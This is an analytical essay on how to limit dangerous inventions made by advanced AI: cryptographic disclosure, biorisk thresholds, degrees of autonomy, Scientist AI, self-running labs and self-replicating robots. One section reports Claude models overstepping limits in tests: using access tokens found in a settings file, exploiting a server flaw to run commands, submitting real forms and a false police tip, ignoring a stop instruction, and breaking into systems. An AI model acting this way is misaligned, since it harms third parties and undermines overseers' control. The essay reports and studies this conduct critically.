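An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size *n*, while the new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × *n*¹⁰. At size 200, the old attack takes 2²⁰⁰ steps and the new one takes far more, about 2¹⁰⁷⁶. At size 1,200, the old attack takes 2¹²⁰⁰ steps and the new one takes far fewer, about 2¹¹⁰². Neither could ever finish at either size, but a theorist would still want to know about the new attack because somebody might shrink the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ factor.

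Independent researchers told NPR that the real attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, which would take far more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Anthropic called its result "a limited signal" that people might later find weaknesses in such lattices (quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'*, 2026). The other three papers made Anthropic more confident in lattices without the extra structure that makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient.

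CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon but advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, since the old ones are much easier for a quantum computer to break. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

Some people thought Anthropic had handled the release badly. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received an advance copy, asked why the company had let fear build up and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne saw little reason to keep the result secret for so long when it had no immediate consequences, according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*.

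Kobeissi's complaint is stronger than Murray's. Two weeks is not long for outsiders to check four difficult papers, but Anthropic could have said on the first day of the rumours that current systems were safe.

### The findings that the companies withheld

On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect some of the encryption in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds*, a report for the news site The Record, that it was unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice papers.

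On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that tests of their unreleased models had turned up weaknesses in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on. Each company made its discovery independently. The flaws are mathematical, so they have always existed. The companies said the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

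The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The statement named no algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their best models, and moved up the switch of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

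Outsiders therefore have to take a lot on trust. The main independent support comes from Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

HeadTopics also reports that, before the rumours began, the NSA had asked the two companies to pause this kind of research and continue it only in tightly defined teams that coordinate with the agency. *The New York Times* reported the request too. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) notes that the NSA did not immediately respond when the news agency AFP asked about it, and that the companies appear to be continuing their tests.

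OpenAI may have had similar worries. The Standard cites a report that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using its models to attack encryption because a major breakthrough could "melt the internet".

### Whether to keep looking for weaknesses

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, argues against slowing the research. Goldwasser wants careful disclosure but thinks nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement cites this argument.

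Events in 2026 support the claim about rediscovery. OpenAI and Anthropic found their weaknesses separately. In July, another team attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route, using a different company's model, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). But all these researchers had access to leading models, so the cases don't show how soon a hostile group would have found the weaknesses.

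Even if rediscovery is likely, the argument also requires that the warning help defenders more than attackers. Suppose a hostile group has a 3% chance each month of finding a weakness in a system, and defenders will take four years to replace the system if they get no warning. The chance that the group finds the weakness before the system is replaced is 1 − 0.97⁴⁸, or about 77%. If a friendly laboratory finds it today and its warning cuts the replacement time to one year, the chance falls to 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%.

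The laboratory also adds some risk. Suppose its finding has a 1% chance of leaking each month, and news that a weakness exists doubles the group's monthly chance to 6%. The risk over the year is then about 58%, well below 77%. But if defenders ignored the warning and took four years, the risk would rise to about 97%, and it would have been better if the laboratory had never looked.

So far the defenders seem to be responding. Nine large technology companies backed the government's advice. The internet company Cloudflare moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027, and about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. NIST plans to retire the older algorithms sooner but has given no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

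The replacements had also been ready for two years. Willison (2026) quotes a July comment that there could be no better time for AI to get good at attacking cryptography, because the world is already choosing new algorithms. But faster replacement won't protect the encrypted data that adversaries are already collecting in the hope of reading it later, because nobody can re-encrypt a stolen copy.

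The reported NSA request is less drastic than the word "pause" suggests. A small team working with the agency could still find weaknesses and warn people, and fewer people could leak them. This may well be a good arrangement for a particular dangerous finding, but it would be a poor one for the whole subject, because cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried to break it and failed.

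### Who gets access

Security researchers usually handle a dangerous flaw by telling the people who can fix it, waiting for the fix, and then publishing. According to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, an AI scan in October 2026 found a bug that could crash Bitcoin's main software, and the developers released a patch before anyone announced the problem. Weaknesses in mathematics are harder to handle because thousands of organisations may have to replace the system, but the companies could still make publication depend on that replacement.

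A company can also restrict who uses an AI that finds flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early use of AI to find flaws in software, and ITWeb reports that it uncovered more than 10,000 serious ones within weeks. OpenAI at first limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Restricting access gives defenders a head start, but this helps only if they use it before others have equally good models.

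Restricted access may exclude the people best able to help. According to The Block and Coin Insider, Chris Peikert, a University of Michigan cryptographer and member of CIRG, wants AI companies to give academics access to their strongest models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones.

Failed attacks on a scheme are useful evidence that it is sound. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a scheme has a serious weakness, and a good model would find such a weakness half the time. One failed attempt lowers the chance to 11%, and three independent failures lower it to 3%. A company that reports only its successful attacks hides most of the evidence that the surviving schemes are sound. Publishing failures also seems fairly safe, although an account of a near miss might help an attacker.

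Restricting access also raises a political problem, because it lets a few companies and officials decide what everyone else may know. Hours before the lattice papers appeared, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with the companies and the relevant agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Such a briefing would let elected representatives question the decision while the method stayed secret.

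### Why biology is harder

Disclosing a dangerous method early so that defenders can respond works much less well when the danger is biological. People can't replace their immune systems the way internet companies can replace an algorithm, and a vaccine takes time to develop, test and distribute.

Someone who steals a code-breaking program can run it at once, but using a stolen biological method also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how far AI supplies that skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

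This result is reassuring about those models and users, but the trial could have missed a modest effect. If it divided people evenly and 10% succeeded without AI, a rise to 15% with AI could easily have been due to chance. The models were also from mid-2025, and the trial did not test experts, who might gain more from a good idea because they already know how to carry it out.

Anthropic uses two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could help with known kinds of weapon, and the higher one if it could help with novel kinds. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests for such thresholds would catch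 a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

That doubt matters because a threshold has no effect until a test shows that a model has crossed it. A company can allow for that uncertainty by setting the threshold well below the level it fears, but it will then restrict some harmless models.

Anthropic's safeguards limit access to the model's abilities, giving approved life scientists fuller answers than other users. A developer can instead leave the most hazardous data out of training. A thief who stole the model and removed its safeguards would still lack that data, but so would vaccine researchers. A very capable model might also work out what was missing, so limits on data look more useful for today's models than for a superintelligence.

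### Judging what experts cannot follow

Every limit on release depends on someone knowing what the invention does. Experts who had spent decades on the subject read the lattice papers, but a superintelligence might produce inventions for which no such experts exist.

Proof checkers can replace some of this expertise in mathematics, where checking is easy. But someone still has to confirm that the checked theorem is the intended one, as the Navier-Stokes proof showed. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University and another member of CIRG, warns in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that this often takes an expert. A correct result can also be dangerous. For example, a proof checker would accept a sound method for breaking all the world's encryption. Knodel (2026) makes a related point in *How to Respond Not if but When*, that a verified proof may not have the security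 consequences people attribute to it.

People can sometimes judge an invention by running it, even if they don't understand how it works. The attack on the weakened version of HAWK takes a few hours, and anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. Running an invention is a good way to confirm that it is dangerous, but a failed demonstration doesn't show that it is safe.

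Independent replication can take longer than discovery. In July, Claude also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Coin Insider reports that Claude took about a week, while two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. If the model produced one such result a week and the two researchers checked one a month, about 40 results would be unchecked after a year. The company could hire more researchers or release less, but having the model spend part of its time making results easier to check seems cheapest.

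Staged trials suit inventions that people can observe but not fully explain, such as drugs. If nobody out of *n* people suffers a certain harm, the true rate is probably below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A trial of 300 people with no cases therefore suggests a rate below 1%, and one of 3,000 a rate below 0.1%. Starting small also limits the damage. If a drug seriously harms 10% of patients, a first trial with 20 people has an 88% chance of revealing it and will harm about two people, while a first trial with 3,000 would harm about 300.

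Releasing an invention in stages works only if a small trial can do only a little harm, and that harm appears soon enough for someone to notice. A drug given to 20 people meets these conditions unless its side effects take years to appear. An organism that spreads by itself and a code-breaking method that anyone can copy don't meet them, so their first release may be the only stage.

AI models are not yet good enough at this kind of judgement to make up for the shortage of expert reviewers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance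 and one scored below it.

With only 92 pairs, a random guesser would score 60% or more about 4% of the time, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often. So the first result is weak evidence that the best model had any skill, and the rerun gives no sign that newer models are better. TASTE measures judgement of research quality, not of danger, so a model might do badly on it and still be good at spotting hazardous inventions. But models that can prove famous theorems have evidently not also learned to judge research.

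Adding more AI reviewers may not help. If 101 reviewers were each right 60% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. But copies of the same model would mostly make the same mistakes, so a majority vote might be little better than one review. The copies might also share the blind spots of the model that made the invention. In the urn example, a second independent review that stopped nine in ten of the remaining dangerous inventions would cut the risk from about 10% to 1%, but one with the same blind spots as the first would leave it at about 10%.

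AI reviewers are more useful when they have to produce something that people can check. On present evidence, a reviewer's opinion that a scheme seems unsafe deserves little trust, but a working attack proves the scheme is unsafe even if the reviewer's general judgement is poor. A company could pay or train reviewing models to find such attacks before each release, though it would still miss dangers that no reviewer could demonstrate.

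People can also design systems to keep working even if they have misjudged an invention. CIRG recommends combining two encryption schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and making each scheme easy to replace. If each has a 5% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 400. The failures might not be independent if one machine is exceptionally good at all the mathematics involved.

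## Limits on what the machine may do itself

People can review an invention before release only if the machine hands it over and waits. A machine with a bank account and a laboratory could make and test the invention without asking anyone, so its owners also have to decide how much it may do by itself.

### Four degrees of autonomy

Batteries are a useful example, because finding a better material takes both calculation and laboratory work. Most lithium-ion batteries contain a flammable liquid that carries charged lithium atoms from one side to the other. A solid that carried them equally well would make fires less likely. A company looking for one could use any of four kinds of system:

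| System | What it does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions | Estimates how well a named solid would carry lithium | What to ask, which solids to make, how to test them, whether to sell the result |
| Performs a bounded service | Simulates thousands of solids and returns the best 20 by Friday | What to order, and what to do with the 20 |
| Acts on its own | Picks solids, buys ingredients, hires a laboratory and plans the next round | The goal, the budget, whether to sell the result |
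| Builds and tests its designs (a robot) | Mixes and bakes the powders, measures them and picks the next batch | The goal, what is on the shelves, whether to sell the result |

LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as one that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. The order for 20 solids by Friday meets this definition if it also limits the computing used, but "Find us the best battery material" does not.

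A software agent with a credit card may be able to do more than a robot arm bolted to a bench. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and which actions are open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but can barely act on the world. Engineers can therefore make a machine less of an agent without making it less intelligent.

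In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) opposes building systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which can be extremely capable but never has all three. On this view, an AI that was brilliant at designing batteries but knew nothing else would be acceptable, and so would a broad adviser that could not act.

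### Dennett's case for tools

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted people to stop well short of building artificial agents. He said in Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* that conscious AI is possible in principle, but that we already have plenty of conscious agents. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), he argued that AI developers are making "tools, not colleagues" and that the great danger is failing to see the difference.

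His best argument is that a robot, like Superman, is too invulnerable to make a credible promise. He asked his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. The difficulty is how to punish the robot if it breaks the contract. Locking it up would hardly inconvenience it, and dismantling it would not kill it if its software survived elsewhere.

A human laboratory manager who breaks a promise not to use a toxic ingredient could lose their job or go to prison. An AI agent running the same laboratory has nothing comparable to lose. Developers might train it to keep its promises anyway, as many people do without fear of punishment, but nobody can yet predict when trained character will carry over to a new situation. The law could punish the agent's owner instead, which would give the owner a reason to keep control of it. This argument doesn't depend on the machine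 being conscious, so it applies to current agents too.

Dennett also worried that people would trust their tools too much. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he described people giving up control in sensible steps, such as leaving arithmetic to a calculator and map-reading to a satellite navigator. He proposed licensing the operators of powerful AI systems, as governments license pharmacists and crane operators. To get a licence, an operator would have to find a system's weaknesses, in a sort of Turing test that tests the judge. He would also treat human-like touches in software as false advertising.

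In 2019 Dennett wrote that AI systems were not agents and that people should keep it that way. Companies now sell AI agents to the public, so following his advice would mean giving up something useful.

### Drexler's separate services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that people can have superintelligent help without a superintelligent agent. He divides design work among several systems. One discusses with customers what they want, and another turns this into exact specifications. A third generates, simulates and scores designs, and others screen the results and store the useful ones. None of them has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. Developers also select each system for efficiency at its task, so any other activity counts against it.

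Drexler applies the same approach to a standard example of AI danger, a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer and kidnaps people to experiment on. He replies that nobody needs to give all of cancer research to one machine. People already divide the work into developing techniques, running experiments, allocating money, treating patients and regulation, and different systems could help with each. Human oversight need not slow design down, because design includes finding out what people want.

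A machine can offer choices without deciding what matters most. Suppose battery A costs $50 and lasts 10 years, B costs $70 and lasts 15, and C costs $75 and lasts 12. The machine can drop C, since B is cheaper and lasts longer, but a person should choose between A and B.

Developers have since instead built general models and adapted them to many tasks. A single model could now fill every role in Drexler's design office. The separation he described is still possible, but developers have to create it by limiting what each copy can see and do. Drexler thought deceptive collusion between AI systems would need peculiar and fragile conditions, which is less reassuring if the designer and its critic are copies of the same model.

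### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, leads the most detailed attempt to build a powerful system that is not an agent. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a machine that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would invent theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The machine could also suggest experiments and check actions that an agent proposed.

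*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how the central component, the Predictor, is meant to work. Other software first labels the training data, separating facts from claims. If a company claims in a brochure that its new solid survives 1,000 charges, the software records as a fact only that the brochure contains this claim. The Predictor estimates the probability that the claim is true.

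For example, suppose 10% of such solids survive 1,000 charges. Companies whose solid survives say so 90% of the time, and companies whose solid fails say the same 60% of the time. The probability that the brochure is right is then

0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

A model trained to imitate brochures would tend to repeat the claim. The Predictor should give 14%, because it treats the brochure as evidence to explain. This is also supposed to keep it from picking up human drives. When a person in the data pleads not to die, the Predictor should learn that people say such things rather than learn to say them itself.

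Training also must not depend on the consequences of predictions. The Predictor learns to fit a fixed set of data, and nobody rewards it for what happens after someone uses an answer. If its score depended on chemists' satisfaction, for instance, it might learn to overrate their favourite materials.

Some predictions change the outcomes they predict. Investors may stay with a battery company if the Predictor gives it a 10% chance of failing and flee if it gives a 90% chance, so either figure could turn out to be right. The 2025 proposal suggests asking about an imaginary world in which the prediction has no effect. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that somebody may still have to choose among several self-consistent answers. In Bengio's design, the program around the Predictor makes this choice, and it must follow rules that people have written in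 advance and can audit.

That outer program also contains a guardrail. Before releasing an answer or letting an agent act, it compares the odds of a particular harm with the odds if it did nothing, and refuses if they rise by more than a set factor. With a limit of 2, it would block an action that raised the chance of a fire from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, but allow one that raised the chance from 20% to 30%, because the odds would rise only from 0.25 to 0.43. The second action adds far more risk, so the guardrail would also need a limit on how much the probability itself can rise. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* adds that when the risk is uncertain, the Predictor could give a range and the guardrail could use the top of that range.

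The main result of 2026 is a proof that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. For a harmful plan to pass the guardrail, the Predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training would push it to do so. Suppose a plan raises 20 questions and the Predictor has a 10% chance of badly underestimating the harm on each. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 20 wrong is 1 in 10²⁰. If a single false belief would cause all 20 errors, the chance could be as high as 10%.

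The proof does not cover honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing, or people who deliberately misuse the Predictor. It also measures harm by what the evidence supports, so a danger that left no trace in the data could go undetected. These are serious omissions for a machine whose purpose is to help invent new things. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling software must achieve but do not supply a finished version, and a proof can't show how well a working system would predict. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends pairing the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls, which seems right given these gaps.

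Turning the Predictor into an agent would be easy. Someone could ask it what to do next to achieve a goal, do that, tell it what happened and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and said that preventing it would take security measures and laws as well as guardrails.

### Harm without an agent

Even a machine that is not an agent can propose something dangerous. Some sulphur-based solids carry lithium very well but give off hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, in damp air. If a search scored materials only on cost and performance, it might put one of these solids at the top of its list. Keeping the machine away from the laboratory would give a chemist the chance to notice the danger, though it would not make the list itself safer.

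A machine can also act through people. Bostrom worried that a question-answering system might recruit people as unwitting tools, a concern Drexler discusses. This could happen without any scheming if developers score advice by its results. Suppose honest advice would bring a benefit of 10 if followed but persuades only half the customers, while slick advice would bring 6 and persuades 95%. The average benefit is 5 for honest advice and 5.7 for slick advice, so training would favour the slick advice.

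Drexler proposes scoring advice by what would happen *if* the customer followed it. The honest advice then scores higher, 10 to 6, and persuasiveness adds nothing to the score. He admits that competition may still favour appealing messages, as it favours news that spreads whether or not it is true.

The chemist may also approve things without understanding them. Dennett noted that even experts will have good reason to trust a powerful tool's judgement over their own. Suppose the machine misjudges an experiment's safety 1% of the time, a chemist does so 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right in about 84% of cases. A chemist who knows this may well stop objecting, and the approval would then add no protection.

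But the chemist should still object if stopping causes little delay. For every 1,000 experiments the machine classifies, the chemist would wrongly disagree about 50 times and rightly disagree about ten times. If all these disagreements were about experiments the machine called safe, and a needless stop wasted one day while an accident wasted 100, heeding the chemist would waste 50 days but prevent the loss of about 1,000, a net saving of about 950. So a human veto can be valuable even when most objections are wrong, as long as people use it and nobody punishes them for false alarms.

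### Claude on live websites

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its Claude models had strayed from their assigned tasks during evaluations and internal use. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 had to work out where a photograph had been taken, but it could not click through a local government's property map. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, it found access tokens, which work like passes, in the website's settings file and used them to get the map data directly from the server. An unreleased model told to fill in a practice copy of a government form submitted the real one when the copy failed to open or was closed by accident.

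Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, after hitting an error in a university's analysis tool, found a flaw that let it run commands on the university's server and used the flaw to finish its calculations.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample text, not trying to deceive anyone. The police website marked the tip as spam on 18 July, but Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

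Most of these tasks look like bounded services, but the models could do more because they had live internet access, and instructions did not reliably restrain them. In another test, Haiku 4.5 also submitted a form several times after Anthropic had told it to stop before the last step, because it expected one more confirmation page. How much a system can do on its own therefore depends on its access as well as its instructions, and a system filling in a practice form on a computer with no internet connection can't submit a real one.

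Anthropic says the real-world effects were minimal and the incidents were much less severe than those it had reported in July and September. In the July cases, models broke into three organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left them connected. Across its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found two recurring problems, which were Claude's tendency to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and its willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. However, one unreleased model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real.

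In response to the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it establishes that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that the company is removing or fixing training tasks that reward models for working around restrictions. When Anthropic tested its new blocking tools, they stopped every reported case, but this is weaker evidence that they would stop workarounds nobody has seen yet.

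The suspension limits what can be learned, because offline tests can't fully show how a model behaves on real websites. It still seems wise, since the alternative was to keep experimenting on organisations that had not agreed to take part. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker check on what models do, so reading a model's reasoning is no substitute for limiting its access.

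### Why competition favours systems that act

Systems that act on their own can learn faster because they don't have to wait for people. Suppose a battery experiment takes two hours. A laboratory that ran day and night could do 360 in a month, choosing each one using all the earlier results. If a chemist had to approve the plan every morning, the laboratory could still do 12 experiments a day, but it would have to choose all 12 before seeing any of that day's results, so it could revise its plan only 30 times in the month.

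The chemist could instead approve a range, such as any mixture of six named powders heated to no more than 900°C. The laboratory would keep nearly all its speed, and the chemist would still decide which risks to take.

Drexler makes a similar argument about competition in general. He expects machines to take over decisions that need great speed, such as steering missiles or trading shares. But he sees little reason for people to give up strategy, because a machine that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. People can take their time over strategy even when the response must be very fast, as American planners did when they revised nuclear strategy over decades.

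Bengio and colleagues are less optimistic because they think competition between companies and countries is selecting for systems that are more autonomous and therefore more dangerous. The rapid spread of agents since 2019 supports their view. Drexler could reply that people still choose the goals. But a range of actions that someone approves in January may be far too wide by March if the machine has learned a great deal in between, so the approval should expire.

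Liability rules could change which systems competing developers have an incentive to build. Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of systems that combine autonomy, generality and superior intelligence, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Developers of more limited tools would get some legal protection.

Suppose an agent would earn a company $1 million a year more than a bounded service, but has a 1% chance each year of doing $200 million of damage. The expected damage is $2 million a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would choose the service. But a company with only $50 million could lose no more than that, so its expected loss would be $0.5 million and it would choose the agent. Dennett's proposal to make operators post bonds would help, because the money for victims would have to be available before any damage occurred.

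### Laboratories that run themselves

In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced that their self-running laboratory, the A-Lab, had made dozens of new inorganic compounds. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software used X-ray patterns to judge what had formed. Outside chemists re-examined the patterns and argued that the software had misread many of them and that the A-Lab had found no new materials.

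If the critics are right, the scoring failed, not the robots. A laboratory like this can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone checks. The battery company's cheapest protection would be to have a few of the best samples tested by people with different instruments before its robot builds on the results.

Physical limits, unlike limits on ideas, still work if the software finds a way round its instructions. A robot cannot use an ingredient that isn't in the building, and a simple heat-sensitive switch can cut the power to a furnace whatever the control program does. The owner loses much of this protection by letting the system order its own supplies. A self-running laboratory should therefore usually have a person in charge of purchases, even if software chooses the experiments.

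The danger also depends on the field of research. A robot that bakes battery powders could start a fire or poison a room, but the harm would probably stay in one place. A biology laboratory could release something that spreads. It could also supply the practical skill that novices lack. So far, that lack of skill has made it harder to build biological weapons than to describe them. If such a laboratory accepts orders over the internet, it needs to check its customers and their requests as well as its robots.

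### Robots that build robots

A robot that makes other robots could eventually multiply without human help. In the World Economic Forum's *Is it dangerous to have robots evolving by themselves?*, Fumiya Iida of the University of Cambridge describes a "mother" robot that built small crawling robots from one to five plastic cubes with a motor inside. The mother robot tested how well each one moved and based the next generation on the best ones. After hundreds of repetitions, the best robots moved twice as fast as the best of the first generation.

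Simulated evolution may produce creatures that could not exist in the real world, and building the designs avoids this problem. The score still isn't foolproof, as shown by the evolved circuit that turned out to be a radio receiver.

Iida argues that the evolving robots "are still, and will always be" within human control, because engineers build up technology piece by piece and understand how it works. These robots were within human control. The "children" were too simple to build anything, so switching off the mother or taking away the cubes would have ended the experiment. But Iida also sees no reason why later robots couldn't become mothers themselves. If they did, control would be much harder. Engineers might understand each part and still be unable to predict what many generations of selection would produce.

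In 2021 Eiben and colleagues proposed central control of robot reproduction. Simple arithmetic strongly supports their proposal. If every robot builds one copy of itself a week, one robot becomes about 67 million after 26 weeks. Destroying 90% of them would set the population back by less than three and a half weeks. A central workshop that builds ten robots a week would make only 260 in the same time, and closing it would stop the growth at once. Inspectors could also examine each new design there before the workshop built it.

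Robots could still evolve under this arrangement, because the workshop could combine and vary the designs of robots that had done well. The main drawbacks would be slower growth and longer journeys for parts, which might matter a lot on a distant planet but seem minor on Earth. The workshop would have to be very secure, because anyone who took it over would control the whole population. The robots should also lack the tools to build one another, since evolution would favour any robot that could reproduce outside the workshop.

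Bengio and colleagues note that an AI system could run as many copies of itself as the available computers allow, so central control would have to cover access to computers. Proposals to ban self-improving AI would go further. Copying is much simpler to limit for a robot that needs motors, batteries and a body, because the parts can be locked away.

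## How much progress to give up for safety

Stopping robots from building one another would sacrifice little progress, because a central workshop could still make them. Giving up a whole field of research might mean losing a cure for cancer. People have argued since 2000 about when safety justifies such a loss.

### Joy and Kurzweil

In an April 2000 essay, Bill Joy worried most about things that can copy themselves, such as engineered germs, microscopic machines and intelligent robots. He wanted people to stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them, an approach he called relinquishment.

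In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that he shared Joy's fears but would give up much less progress. He supported a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that engineers should not build devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also liked a design in which each device must fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, so that the server's operators could prevent unwanted copying.

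Part of the disagreement was about benefits. Joy called economic growth largely a blessing but doubted that much more of it would make people happier. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that research on their treatments had stopped because somebody might misuse it. This is a good argument against banning biotechnology but a weaker one against banning self-copying microscopic machines, which have not produced any treatments.

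Joy and Kurzweil also disagreed about enforcement. Joy's best example was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, followed by treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He admitted that commercial technologies would need inspections on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets. Kurzweil thought that a broad ban would drive research underground and leave only terrorists with deadly expertise. He wrote elsewhere that stopping these technologies would mean abolishing free enterprise. The futurist Max More also considered Joy's plan unrealistic, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000).

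The historical evidence on whether countries keep to limits on dangerous technology is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, but most countries have never built such weapons.

Joy's strongest point was that an idea, unlike uranium, can't be locked up once others have copied it. But a society that gives up a technology by mistake can usually resume the research later, although that won't help anyone who died in the meantime.

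Kurzweil expected defences to keep up with threats, as he thought they had with computer viruses. He thought these viruses did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks did good. He accepted that they rarely kill anyone, but expected people to respond much more vigorously to a lethal threat. But people could do so only if the first disaster left them able to respond.

### A rule for when to stop

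Neither man tried to calculate how much danger a given amount of progress would justify. The Stanford economist Charles Jones did. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, imagines an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. The model uses these quantities:

- *T* is the number of years for which people run the AI.
- *g* is the growth in consumption per person in each of those years. Jones uses 10%, about five times the American average over the past 150 years.
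- δ is the chance of extinction in each of those years.
- *c* is consumption per person, which rises from *c*₀ to *c*₀*e*ᵍᵀ.
- *u*(*c*) is the well-being that a person gets from a year of life at that level of consumption. Being dead counts as zero.

The chance of surviving all *T* years is *e*^(−δ*T*), so people should choose *T* to maximise *e*^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*).

One more year of AI brings a chance δ of losing *u*(*c*). It also raises consumption by *g* × *c*, and each extra dollar adds *u*′(*c*) to well-being. The extra year is therefore worthwhile only while δ × *u*(*c*) is less than *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*). Rearranging this gives the stopping rule:

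stop when *v*(*c*) = *g* ÷ δ, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) ÷ (*c* × *u*′(*c*))

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is now about 6.

If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/δ is 5, which is below *v*'s starting value of 6, so people should never start the AI. If the risk is 1%, *g*/δ is 10, and they should run the AI until they are rich enough for *v* to reach 10. Jones made up both risks to illustrate the rule.

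How long this takes depends on γ, a number that measures how fast extra income loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much. With a yearly risk of 1%, the best choices are:

| γ | Years of AI | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
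| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
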